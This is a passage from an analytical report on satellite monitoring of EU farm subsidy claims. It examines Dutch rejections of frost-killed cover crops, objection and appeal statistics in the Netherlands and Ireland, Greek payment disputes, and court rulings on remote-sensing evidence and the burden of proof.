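Inspections provide the strongest support for his view. The NVWA, the Dutch food and product safety authority, inspects a sample of farms, and the ministry reported that the NVWA's findings in 2025 and earlier years did not differ from RVO's assessments. RVO also trains its algorithms on field observations. After farm representatives presented individual cases in meetings on 29 April and 7 May, RVO compared the cases with its own data and found no pattern of error.

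These checks provide the least evidence about green cover. The NVWA comparison supported the results for activities where an official had examined every red parcel, but the disputed green cover rejections were issued without that step. Comparing a farmer's case with RVO's own data cannot reveal an error if the data are images in which dead mustard resembles bare soil. The Ministerie van LVVN's *Verslag informele Landbouw- en Visserijraad 3-5 mei 2026* (2026) is more cautious, reporting that satellite results "usually" agreed with aerial photos and field checks.

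Flach, Koorevaar and colleagues (2026) made the farmers' case in *Motie van het lid Flach c.s*, pointing out that checks the year before, in 2024, had found few problems with green fallow, and that arable farmers were now losing thousands of euros on work they had paid for. They thought the algorithm fitted farm practice poorly, especially for frost-killed cover. The minister said the earlier samples had already shown that fields often differed from claims. Neither side gave failure rates for each activity, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile. Flach agreed to hold the motion over until the ministry had met the sector.

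Both sides can also be right because the percentage depends on which farms are counted. About 34,000 farms took part in the eco-scheme in 2025, and roughly 1% of them received the 386 higher payments. Among the files that RVO reassessed, the share was up to 29%. The first figure is a fair measure of how much the frost problem disturbed the scheme as a whole, and the second is more relevant to a farmer whose cover crop was rejected.

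Van Essen's conclusion is harder to defend for green cover than for the system as a whole. He gave no threshold for "structural", and he did not change his conclusion when the known corrections rose from a few dozen parcels to 386 files. The frost error also has a known cause, a rule based on living leaves, which will misjudge the same crops every time they freeze. Most people would call that structural even if it affects few farms. Van Essen acknowledged that satellite images can be complex to interpret when a crop has frozen, dried out or been mown.

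The debate often confused this problem with drought, which is a separate one. Flach and colleagues argued that herb mixtures on green fallow had come up late in the dry spring of 2025, and that farmers did not know how to claim force majeure. In such a case the software may have correctly detected bare soil, so the farmer needs an official with the authority to excuse the failure, not better images. The re-review of green cover did not test whether RVO had excused farmers when it should have.

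### How one rejection can cost more than the work

The scheme pays €60 per hectare for bronze, €100 for silver and €200 for gold, so a small mistake on green cover can cost a farmer a large sum. In the ministry's example, a farmer's activities are worth €125 per hectare, which pays €100. If one of them partly fails and the value falls to €95, the payment drops to €60.

| Value of approved activities | Payment in 2026 | Planned payment from 2027 |
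|---|---|---|
| €125 per hectare | €100 (silver) | €125 |
| €95 per hectare | €60 (bronze) | €95 |
| Loss when the value falls from €125 to €95 | €40 | €30 |

On a 50-hectare farm, work worth €1,500 disappears from the claim and the farmer loses €2,000. If silver starts at €100 per hectare, as the example suggests, a fall from €101 to €99 per hectare would also cost the farmer €40 per hectare, or €2,000 in total, although the missing work is worth only €100. A farm that drops from gold to silver loses €100 per hectare.

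Farmers must reach a minimum number of points for each environmental goal, so a farmer who relied on green cover for one goal may lose the whole eco-payment if RVO rejects the cover. The ministry acknowledged that one failed activity can have major financial consequences and that the steps can create perverse incentives.

Some errors also don't appear in these figures because payments move in steps. A farmer whose approved work falls from €125 to €105 would stay in silver and lose nothing, so the file would not be among the 1,345 even if the rejection was wrong. An official could also approve one of two wrongly rejected parcels without lifting the farm to the next step. The 386 cases therefore include only farmers whose payment rose, and RVO may have corrected mistakes in other files without changing the payment.

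### The objections and the images

By 28 August, RVO had received 5,306 objections to its decisions for 2025 and settled 168 of them, about 3%. If each objection came from a different farm, about 12% of the country's CAP applicants had objected.

Not all of these objections concern satellites, because they can dispute any part of the decision, including basic income support. One objection can also dispute several points. RVO does not record which parts of a decision an objection is about, so it could not tell parliament how many concerned green cover or any other activity. The ministry had written in May that it would benefit from every signal that could help test the system in its first year of large-scale use. The objections are probably its largest collection of such signals, so not recording what they are about is a missed chance to learn.

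Many farmers may have filed a placeholder objection at first. Dutch law gives them six weeks to object, and they can add their reasons afterwards. RVO gave them six weeks to do so instead of the usual four because the decisions arrived during the application period and the start of the growing season. This partly explains why RVO had settled so few objections by August. Still, it had settled only about seven a week on average since it began sending decisions in March, and at that pace the rest would take 14 years.

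Farmers who took no photos have the hardest case to make. Koorevaar asked what they could do, since many had received their decision when the parcel was already in use for the next crop. Van Essen answered that they can still object, and can send in cultivation records or details of the work they did. RVO will also consider the satellite images and other data behind its original assessment. A seed invoice and a sowing date help show that a frost-sensitive crop was on the land, but not that it covered 80% of the soil.

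Koorevaar also asked whether farmers always receive the satellite images for the entire period. Van Essen replied that RVO provides the images and data it used, as far as they relate to the period in which the farmer had to meet the condition. A farmer who thinks something is missing can tell RVO and raise it in the objection. The farmer may need images that RVO did not use, such as a clear one from just before the frost that shows a dense green crop. Farmers can look for these in the Netherlands Space Agency's public satellite data portal, though they would have to know which dates matter and how to read a curve.

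The ministry does not appear to have published new figures on the objections since August. In November, the column *Een satelliet ziet veel, maar lang niet alles* (2026), in the farming paper Nieuwe Oogst, described the growing use of satellite images to assess eco-scheme claims and assured farmers that they could do something in response.

### Fewer participants and new rules

Bromet had doubted in April that farmers would drop out. By June the ministry knew that 32,052 farmers had joined the eco-scheme for 2026, about 6% fewer than the year before. The number of farmers claiming any CAP payment had fallen by only 1%, to 43,276. If eco-scheme participation had also fallen by 1%, about 1,700 more farmers would have taken part.

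Rejections are a likely reason for some of these departures, but nobody has measured how many. In an internal note of 29 May, officials attributed the fall partly to enforcement, including satellite monitoring and the rule that only results count. The note has the same title as the June letter, the Ministerie van LVVN's *Kamerbrief Eco-regeling en gecombineerde opgave 2026* (2026). Van Essen was more cautious in August, saying that some former participants had stopped farming or handed over the farm, and that a lower payment than expected may have influenced some of those who still claimed other support. The ministry had also reduced the value of growing nitrogen-fixing crops for 2026, which could have made the scheme less attractive to farmers who had no trouble with satellite monitoring. Comparing departure rates among farmers with and without a rejection would give a better answer, and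 RVO has the data to do it.

The 2026 season again brought heat and drought, and the ministry changed the conditions before the software applied them. It moved the assessment date for three eco-activities to 1 July and gave farmers longer to send geotagged photos. Van Essen also intended to designate the whole country as an area of extreme drought and to accept force majeure for several eco-scheme conditions and two conditionality rules. This would spare farmers from having to prove that drought hit their fields, which many had been unable to do in 2025, but it would not help those whose cover crops freeze.

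The larger changes are planned for 2027. Farmers would receive the full value of the activities they carried out correctly, so the farmer in the ministry's example would get €125 instead of €100, or €95 instead of €60. Farmers would still need five points but could earn some of them under any environmental goal, which would make them less likely to lose the entire payment over one rejection. The ministry is also having the value of each activity recalculated, because some may pay too little and others too much.

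Paying by value removes the sudden drops, but also the margin that protected some farmers. Under the stepped payments, if silver starts at €100, a farmer with activities worth €125 could have up to €25 rejected without losing money. From 2027 every wrong rejection would cost the farmer something, but often too little to be worth an objection. RVO would then hear about fewer of its mistakes unless it looked for them.

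Sanctions would become stricter at the same time. Until now, a farmer whose activity failed a sample check by RVO or the NVWA usually received a warning first and had the payment cut only after a repeat. From 2027, farmers who did not withdraw a failed activity in time would no longer get a warning first. Activities that RVO can fully monitor would carry no sanctions, following the Commission's reasoning that deterrence is unnecessary when an agency checks every farmer. If RVO counts green cover among these activities, a farmer with a frozen cover crop would risk losing the payment for it but no further penalty.

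## Farmers' objections, appeals and court rulings

The 5,306 Dutch objections to decisions for 2025 went first to RVO, the agency that made them. A farmer who loses there can appeal to a tribunal outside the agency, and other EU countries offer similar routes. In these cases the agency has to explain how it interpreted an image, and the farmer can respond with her own evidence.

### From the agency to the court

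| | Netherlands | Ireland | Bavaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| First challenge | Objection to RVO | Appeal to the Agriculture Appeals Office | Objection to the authority, or a lawsuit straight away |
| Time limit | 6 weeks | 3 months | 1 month |
| Next step | College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven, the trade and industry appeals tribunal | High Court | Administrative court |

Under the *Agriculture Appeals Regulations 2002* (Irish Statute Book, 2002), the Irish appeal period runs from the day the department notifies the farmer. It is the longest of the three, but the appeals office enforces it. One farmer appealed on 31 July 2020 against a letter dated 30 September 2019, and the office refused the appeal as seven months late, according to an answer published by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2021). The office's director can accept a late appeal in exceptional circumstances.

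The *Agriculture Appeals Act 2001*, as consolidated by the Law Reform Commission (2025), lets Irish appeals officers decide a case afresh, whatever reasons the department gave. They must hold a private hearing if the farmer asks for one and give written reasons for their decisions, and they may take evidence on oath. The minister appoints them from the civil service, but the Act makes them independent in their work.

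The Dutch tribunal starts from the agency's control report and asks whether the farmer has given a concrete reason to doubt it. A farmer with a believable account but no documents therefore has a better chance before an Irish appeals officer, who can take her testimony under oath and decide the facts anew.

The best time to dispute a satellite finding is before the decision, while the crop may still be standing. The Polish paying agency, ARiMR, sent farmers monitoring results on 25 July and 28 August 2025 and accepted replies until 15 September, according to its *Dopłaty 2025* (2025). A farmer who first heard of a problem in the second message had 18 days to reply. In Austria, the paying agency AMA's leaflet *Merkblatt Flächenmonitoring 2026* sets out which conditions the monitoring covers and which proof the agency accepts, so farmers can check in spring what to photograph.

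### Irish appeals in numbers

Ireland publishes some of the clearest figures on farm appeals, and farmers are winning fewer of them.

| Year | Appeals received | Appeals with at least some success |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 624 | 48% |
| 2024 | 483 | 43% |
| 2025 | 417 | 34% |

The appeal numbers for 2023 and 2024 and the 2024 outcomes come from the Irish Farmers Journal's *Over 100 SCEP appeals made in 2024*. The rest come from McCárthaigh's *Two-thirds of farmers fail to overturn decisions on agriculture supports* (2026).

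The office closed 488 appeals in 2025. It allowed 80 in full and disallowed 236, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *Majority of farmers lose appeals against Department scheme decisions*. In 69 cases the department revised its own decision, but only after the farmer had gone to an outside body. Another 85 appeals were invalid, late or withdrawn. The remaining 18 must have been partial successes. Excluding the 85, farmers had some success in 41% of cases.

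Most of these appeals did not involve satellites. The largest group, 142 appeals, concerned a programme for beef herds, and 61 concerned investment grants. One farmer lost a grant because he had paid for the work from an account he shared with his wife, who farmed separately, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *Farmers win only a third of appeals against Department*.

Basic income support, which does involve the AMS, drew 67 appeals in 2024 and 65 in 2025. Appeals about the beef programme rose from 104 to 142 over the same period. The total fell only because appeals about all other schemes dropped from 312 to 210, so the decline isn't evidence that farmers had fewer complaints about satellite checks.

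Few AMS queries can have led to an appeal. Agriland's *Over 5,500 AMS notifications sent to farmers this year* gives the number the department had sent since June of one season. Even if all 65 basic income appeals in 2025 had concerned the AMS, that would be about one for every 85 notifications in a season with that many. Many farmers will have moved a boundary or sent a photo and kept their payment, while others may have given up a parcel that met the rules.

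The appeals office attributed the fall in appeals to farmers' greater awareness of the rules and to online applications that catch errors early. In *Fully Functional Agricultural Appeals Mechanism Needed Urgently*, John Curran of the Irish Farmers' Association also credited early checks but asked the minister for more resources for the office. Satellite warnings can explain only part of the decline, because appeals had already fallen from 809 in 2021 to 624 in 2023, the first year of the AMS.

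Even the published waiting times are hard to interpret. McCárthaigh reported an average of 80 days per appeal, within the three-month target, while the Irish Farmers Journal reported that the office had closed only 98 appeals within the target. The two figures probably measure different things, because otherwise nearly all the other 390 appeals must have closed just after the deadline.

A farmer who loses an appeal can ask the director to review the officer's decision. In 2025 the director changed the outcome, at least partly, in 8 of 20 reviews. The reviewed decisions were presumably among the more doubtful ones, but the result suggests that having a second person check decisions is worthwhile. A seven-member panel, including two people with a farming background, is due to take over these reviews.

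The law that creates the panel would also restrict the use of new evidence. Under the rules in force in July 2025, an appeals officer could revise a decision at any time if new facts emerged. Once the change takes effect, a party will have to request a revision within six months, so a farmer who finds a clear satellite image a year later will be too late.

### Greek farmers ask for a way to object

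By May 2026, Greece's tax authority, AADE, had taken over farm payments from the scandal-hit agency OPEKEPE. Just before that month's payment, Agronews reported that monitoring was causing problems and that producers were demanding a way to object.

AADE still made the payment, which came to almost €185 million for 163,663 recipients, about €1,130 each, according to the final version of that article, Agronews' *Κοντά στα 185 εκατ. ευρώ ανήλθε τελικά το ποσό της πληρωμής*. After AADE offset sums against the payments, about €180 million reached 158,883 people. The other 4,780 apparently received nothing.

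By 18 June farmers could file administrative appeals about support measures for 2024 and 2025 on AADE's website with their personal login, according to the Greek news site iefimerida.gr. Greek law requires this type of appeal before a person can go to court. On 8 September, when the crops in dispute were at least a year old, AADE opened a separate online application for appeals against the final payments for 2025, the site also reported.

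In June, Agronews reported that AADE would correct farmers' claims only after a field visit. A visit in the summer of 2026 can show whether a parcel contains a shed or a row of olive trees, but it comes too late to check conditions such as whether the soil had green cover the previous winter.

Agronews also said one principle was heard throughout the new authority: what is not checked is not paid. Taken literally, this would leave farmers unpaid for yellow parcels, which Ireland treats much like green ones. A Greek farmer could then lose money because of clouds, even though no one had found a fault on her land.

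### Five Dutch parcels without a catch crop

Court cases take years, so most rulings to date concern claims from before the AMS, when officials read the images. The College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven (2024) had to decide whether a farmer had grown catch crops on five parcels in 2021. Farmers sow these after or under the main crop to take up leftover nutrients. The crops had to be present for eight weeks from 15 October, and without them the farmer risked losing part of the payment.

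A contractor assessed the images first, and RVO officials then made the final assessment. The farmer received a control report containing both. In an interim ruling in November 2023, the tribunal found that the table of the contractor's findings seemed to contradict itself or the images. This was a concrete reason for doubt, so the minister could not simply rely on the report. The tribunal gave him eight weeks to repair or replace the decision.

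In a new decision, which arrived late, the minister explained that the contractor's table was only preliminary and that RVO's assessment prevailed where the two differed. Officials had given the parcels a code that meant either too little crop or a forbidden activity, such as mowing, grazing or spraying. A farmer who gets that code does not know which of these to disprove, although the minister later made clear that this case was about the crop.

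The images showed the parcels in green, which according to the report meant that nothing was growing there. They were presumably false-colour images, which usually show near-infrared light as red, so living plants look red and bare soil looks greenish.

The farmer replied that maize stubble 10 to 20 centimetres high had stood above the grass and could have blurred the picture. He also sent a contractor's invoice, dated August 2021, for sowing grass under the maize in June, and said that the contractor could testify. The judge said that green in the picture meant no plants at all, and that the invoice did not in itself cast doubt on the report. Grass sown under maize in June may fail in the shade, so an invoice for sowing does not show whether grass was growing there in October.

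The farmer also argued that someone should have visited the parcels. The tribunal disagreed, because EU rules at the time allowed remote sensing and the images were clear enough. He lost the case, although the minister had to refund his €184 court fee.

The interim ruling won the farmer a better explanation but no money. It still had some value, because the judge had compared the report with the images and noticed that they did not seem to match. That check depended on the farmer going to court and on the report containing the first reading as well as the final one, since the judge would have found no contradiction if RVO had sent only the final code.

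### Rushes, leases and gullies

A farming partnership did better in a case about its 2020 payment, decided by the College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven (2022). It had claimed 132.94 hectares. RVO at first accepted 96.90 hectares and cut the payment further because of the gap between the two areas, which left €25,886.76. After the partnership objected, and before the case went to court, RVO accepted 122.40 hectares and raised the payment by more than €19,000 to €45,179.13.

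Two of the disputed parcels contained soft rush, a wetland plant that does not count as grass or fodder under the rules. In aerial photos, the rejected parts looked brown and woolly, while the accepted parts were green. The partnership argued that the rushes did not dominate and that grass grew through them. The judge looked at the photos and found it plausible that the rejected parts were mostly rushes. The ruling does not mention software.

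The partnership won on two other parcels, which it said it leased from the state forestry service. The minister admitted that one belonged to the farm but said he could not yet assess it because the land register had no reference parcel there. The tribunal rejected this as a reason to refuse payment. The lease for the other parcel lacked the cadastral number, but at the hearing the partnership's representative pointed to an e-mail from the forestry service and a map. The tribunal annulled the decision because the minister had not given adequate reasons, and ordered him to decide again within eight weeks.

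The partnership's lease documents were still as good as evidence in 2022 as they had been in 2020. Its claim about grass among the rushes depended on the field's earlier condition, which nobody could inspect any more. Dated close-up photos might have helped.

Another partnership got most of what it wanted because officials changed the criterion. In 2018 it had applied for payment entitlements, which farmers needed to receive basic payments, for a 34.54-hectare parcel of natural grassland. Inspectors visited in July 2019 to judge how it had used the land in 2018. They measured patches of sea buckthorn and brambles, and marked two gullies on an aerial photo from 2018. After a colleague reviewed the report, one inspector added that he had found no sign of mowing in 2018.

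The minister refused the entitlements for the whole parcel. Shortly before a hearing in November 2020, he asked for a postponement, and in December he granted 31.83 of the 34.54 entitlements. He now accepted that in 2018, unlike in the years before and after, farmers only had to keep such land mostly free of scrub and rough growth, and that this farmer had done so. The decision no longer depended on whether the land had been mown.

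He did this without a court order. The College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven (2021) then ruled only on the remaining 2.71 hectares of gullies and rough ground, and declared that part of the appeal unfounded. The partnership had signed the inspectors' findings and had not disputed this area. It formally lost, but it still got 92% of what it had asked for.

### A Bavarian case with software

In *Kürzung von Direktzahlungen wegen unterlassenen Mulchens* (2024), the administrative court in Würzburg (VG Würzburg) ruled on the case of a farmer who had lost direct payments because he had not mulched his land. The old CAP rules still applied, but Bavaria was already running an automated system that analysed Sentinel data, the kind of software that now checks every claim. The case also involved an on-the-spot check.

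The farmer said he had not mulched because his mulcher was broken and he had extra work on his Christmas trees before the holidays. The court held that neither reason was force majeure and dismissed his claim. His defence accepted what the check had found, so the ruling gives little indication of how a court would treat a farmer who says that the software is wrong.

A farmer challenging a finding would probably need to do more than criticise the algorithm, because the Dutch tribunal tests whether there is a concrete reason to doubt the finding about a particular parcel. If agencies published an error rate for red parcels, it would not show which ones were wrongly flagged, but it could lead a judge to give less weight to a finding that rests on software alone.

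### Who has to prove what

Images are often inconclusive, and the outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof. The administrative court in Bayreuth divided this burden in *Kürzung der Zahlungen im Rahmen des Bayerischen Kulturlandschaftsprogrammes (KULAP)* (2023). The farmer must prove that she meets the criteria for the payment, and the authority must prove that she broke an obligation attached to it.

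On the same day, the court ruled for a farmer in another case, *Erfolgreiche Klage auf Förderung für Agrarumwelt- und Klimamaßnahmen* (VG Bayreuth, 2023). He took part in a scheme to protect birds and wild plants on arable land, which requires farmers to leave the land alone until 30 June and allows mulching only after 31 August. The court held that the authority had to prove a breach of such obligations. It also held that it was not bound by an expert's statement, especially when there were concrete signs that something else might have happened.

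This principle would help farmers challenge a satellite finding, which is also a technical assessment that may have another explanation. If frost killed a cover crop, for example, a weather record could be the concrete sign.

The burden of proof matters more for some software errors than for others. If a scheme required mowing for payment and the detector misses a cut under cloud, the farmer has to prove that she mowed. If mowing was forbidden at the time and the detector reports a cut that never happened, the authority has to prove the breach. Equally weak satellite evidence can therefore lead to opposite results, with the farmer worse off in the first case.

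On-the-spot checks can also count against farmers. The VG Würzburg (2026) dismissed a claim in a case about payments for farming in disadvantaged areas after such a check had found differences in area. The parties disputed scrub, the accuracy of a GPS device and whether grazing alone was enough. The court held that the authority may refuse the aid if the farmer misses a single condition even once, and that the principle of proportionality does not prevent this. An official reviewing such a case may therefore be unable to excuse a small fault, even with all the information.

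Inspectors' photos were the decisive evidence in a Dutch case about weedkiller, which Sentinel data could not have shown. In April 2019 an inspector noticed dying plants on ditch banks beside a partnership's field, photographed them and took a sample that contained the weedkiller glyphosate. The rules forbade spraying the banks. One partner told the inspector that he had been concentrating on driving straight along the fence and had not noticed the spray drifting.

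The partnership later suggested that the photos showed loose cuttings. It also pointed out mistakes in the paperwork, including a sample weight of 200 milligrams instead of 200 grams. The College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven (2021) found these mistakes too minor to matter, because the photos, the laboratory result and the partner's statements were consistent. It upheld a 5% cut in the partnership's payments instead of the usual 3%, since the damage extended over at least 450 metres.

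The mistake in the catch crop report mattered more because it concerned what the images showed, and the images were the only evidence of the breach. A red parcel under the AMS usually resembles that case more than the weedkiller case, because there is only one type of evidence unless an official obtains something else.

### What appeals can show

The success rate of appeals does not measure an agency's error rate. In a hypothetical example, two agencies each refuse payment to 2,000 farmers, for one parcel each. The first decides months after the season, when many farmers can no longer prove their case. The second decides quickly, which makes a case easier to prove and encourages more of the wrongly refused farmers to appeal.

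| | Slow agency | Quick agency |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 200 of 2,000 (10%) |
| Appeals by wrongly refused farmers | 50 (5%) | 20 (10%) |
| Appeals by correctly refused farmers | 20 (2%) | 36 (2%) |
| Wrongly refused farmers who can prove their case | 25 | 20 |
| Success rate | 25 of 70 (36%) | 20 of 56 (36%) |

The slow agency makes five times as many mistakes, but both agencies have the same success rate. Ireland's 34% could likewise come from a department that is usually right or one that is often wrong.

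Farmers who appeal also differ from those who do not. A farmer with €19,000 at stake can justify hiring a representative. The farmer in the catch crop case paid a court fee of €184, almost as much as the highest Dutch eco-payment for one hectare. Filing an objection with the agency costs less, but it still takes an evening of paperwork and some confidence in dealing with officials.

Delay weakens the farmer's evidence more than the agency's. In February 2026 the WSA w Poznaniu (2026), the regional administrative court in Poznań, set aside two agency decisions about a farmer's direct payments for 2018. If the agency has to establish again how he used his land, it will have to look back almost eight years. Satellite images from 2018 still exist, but the stubble is gone and few farmers keep photos for that long.

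Two days later the court in Gorzów (WSA w Gorzowie Wielkopolskim, 2026) also set aside the decisions at both levels of the agency on procedural grounds, in a case about payments for land with natural constraints. In both cases the agency's regional office had reviewed the first decision and failed to correct it. An internal review can repeat the first office's mistakes, particularly if it works from the same file.

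Courts and offices also count results differently. The Dutch partnership that received 92% of its entitlements is recorded as having lost, while the Irish office counts a revision by the department as a success for the farmer. The two countries' success rates would therefore not be comparable even if their farmers and rules were the same. An agency would learn more from appeals by recording which condition each one concerned, what evidence the farmer sent and why the outcome changed.

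Appeals also reveal only wrong refusals. A farmer whose unmown meadow passes as mown has no reason to write to the agency, and neighbours do not see the result. Auditors look for such payments but do not count wrong refusals. An agency that adjusted its thresholds only after losing appeals would mark fewer and fewer parcels red, and would not hear from the farmers it had started to pay by mistake.
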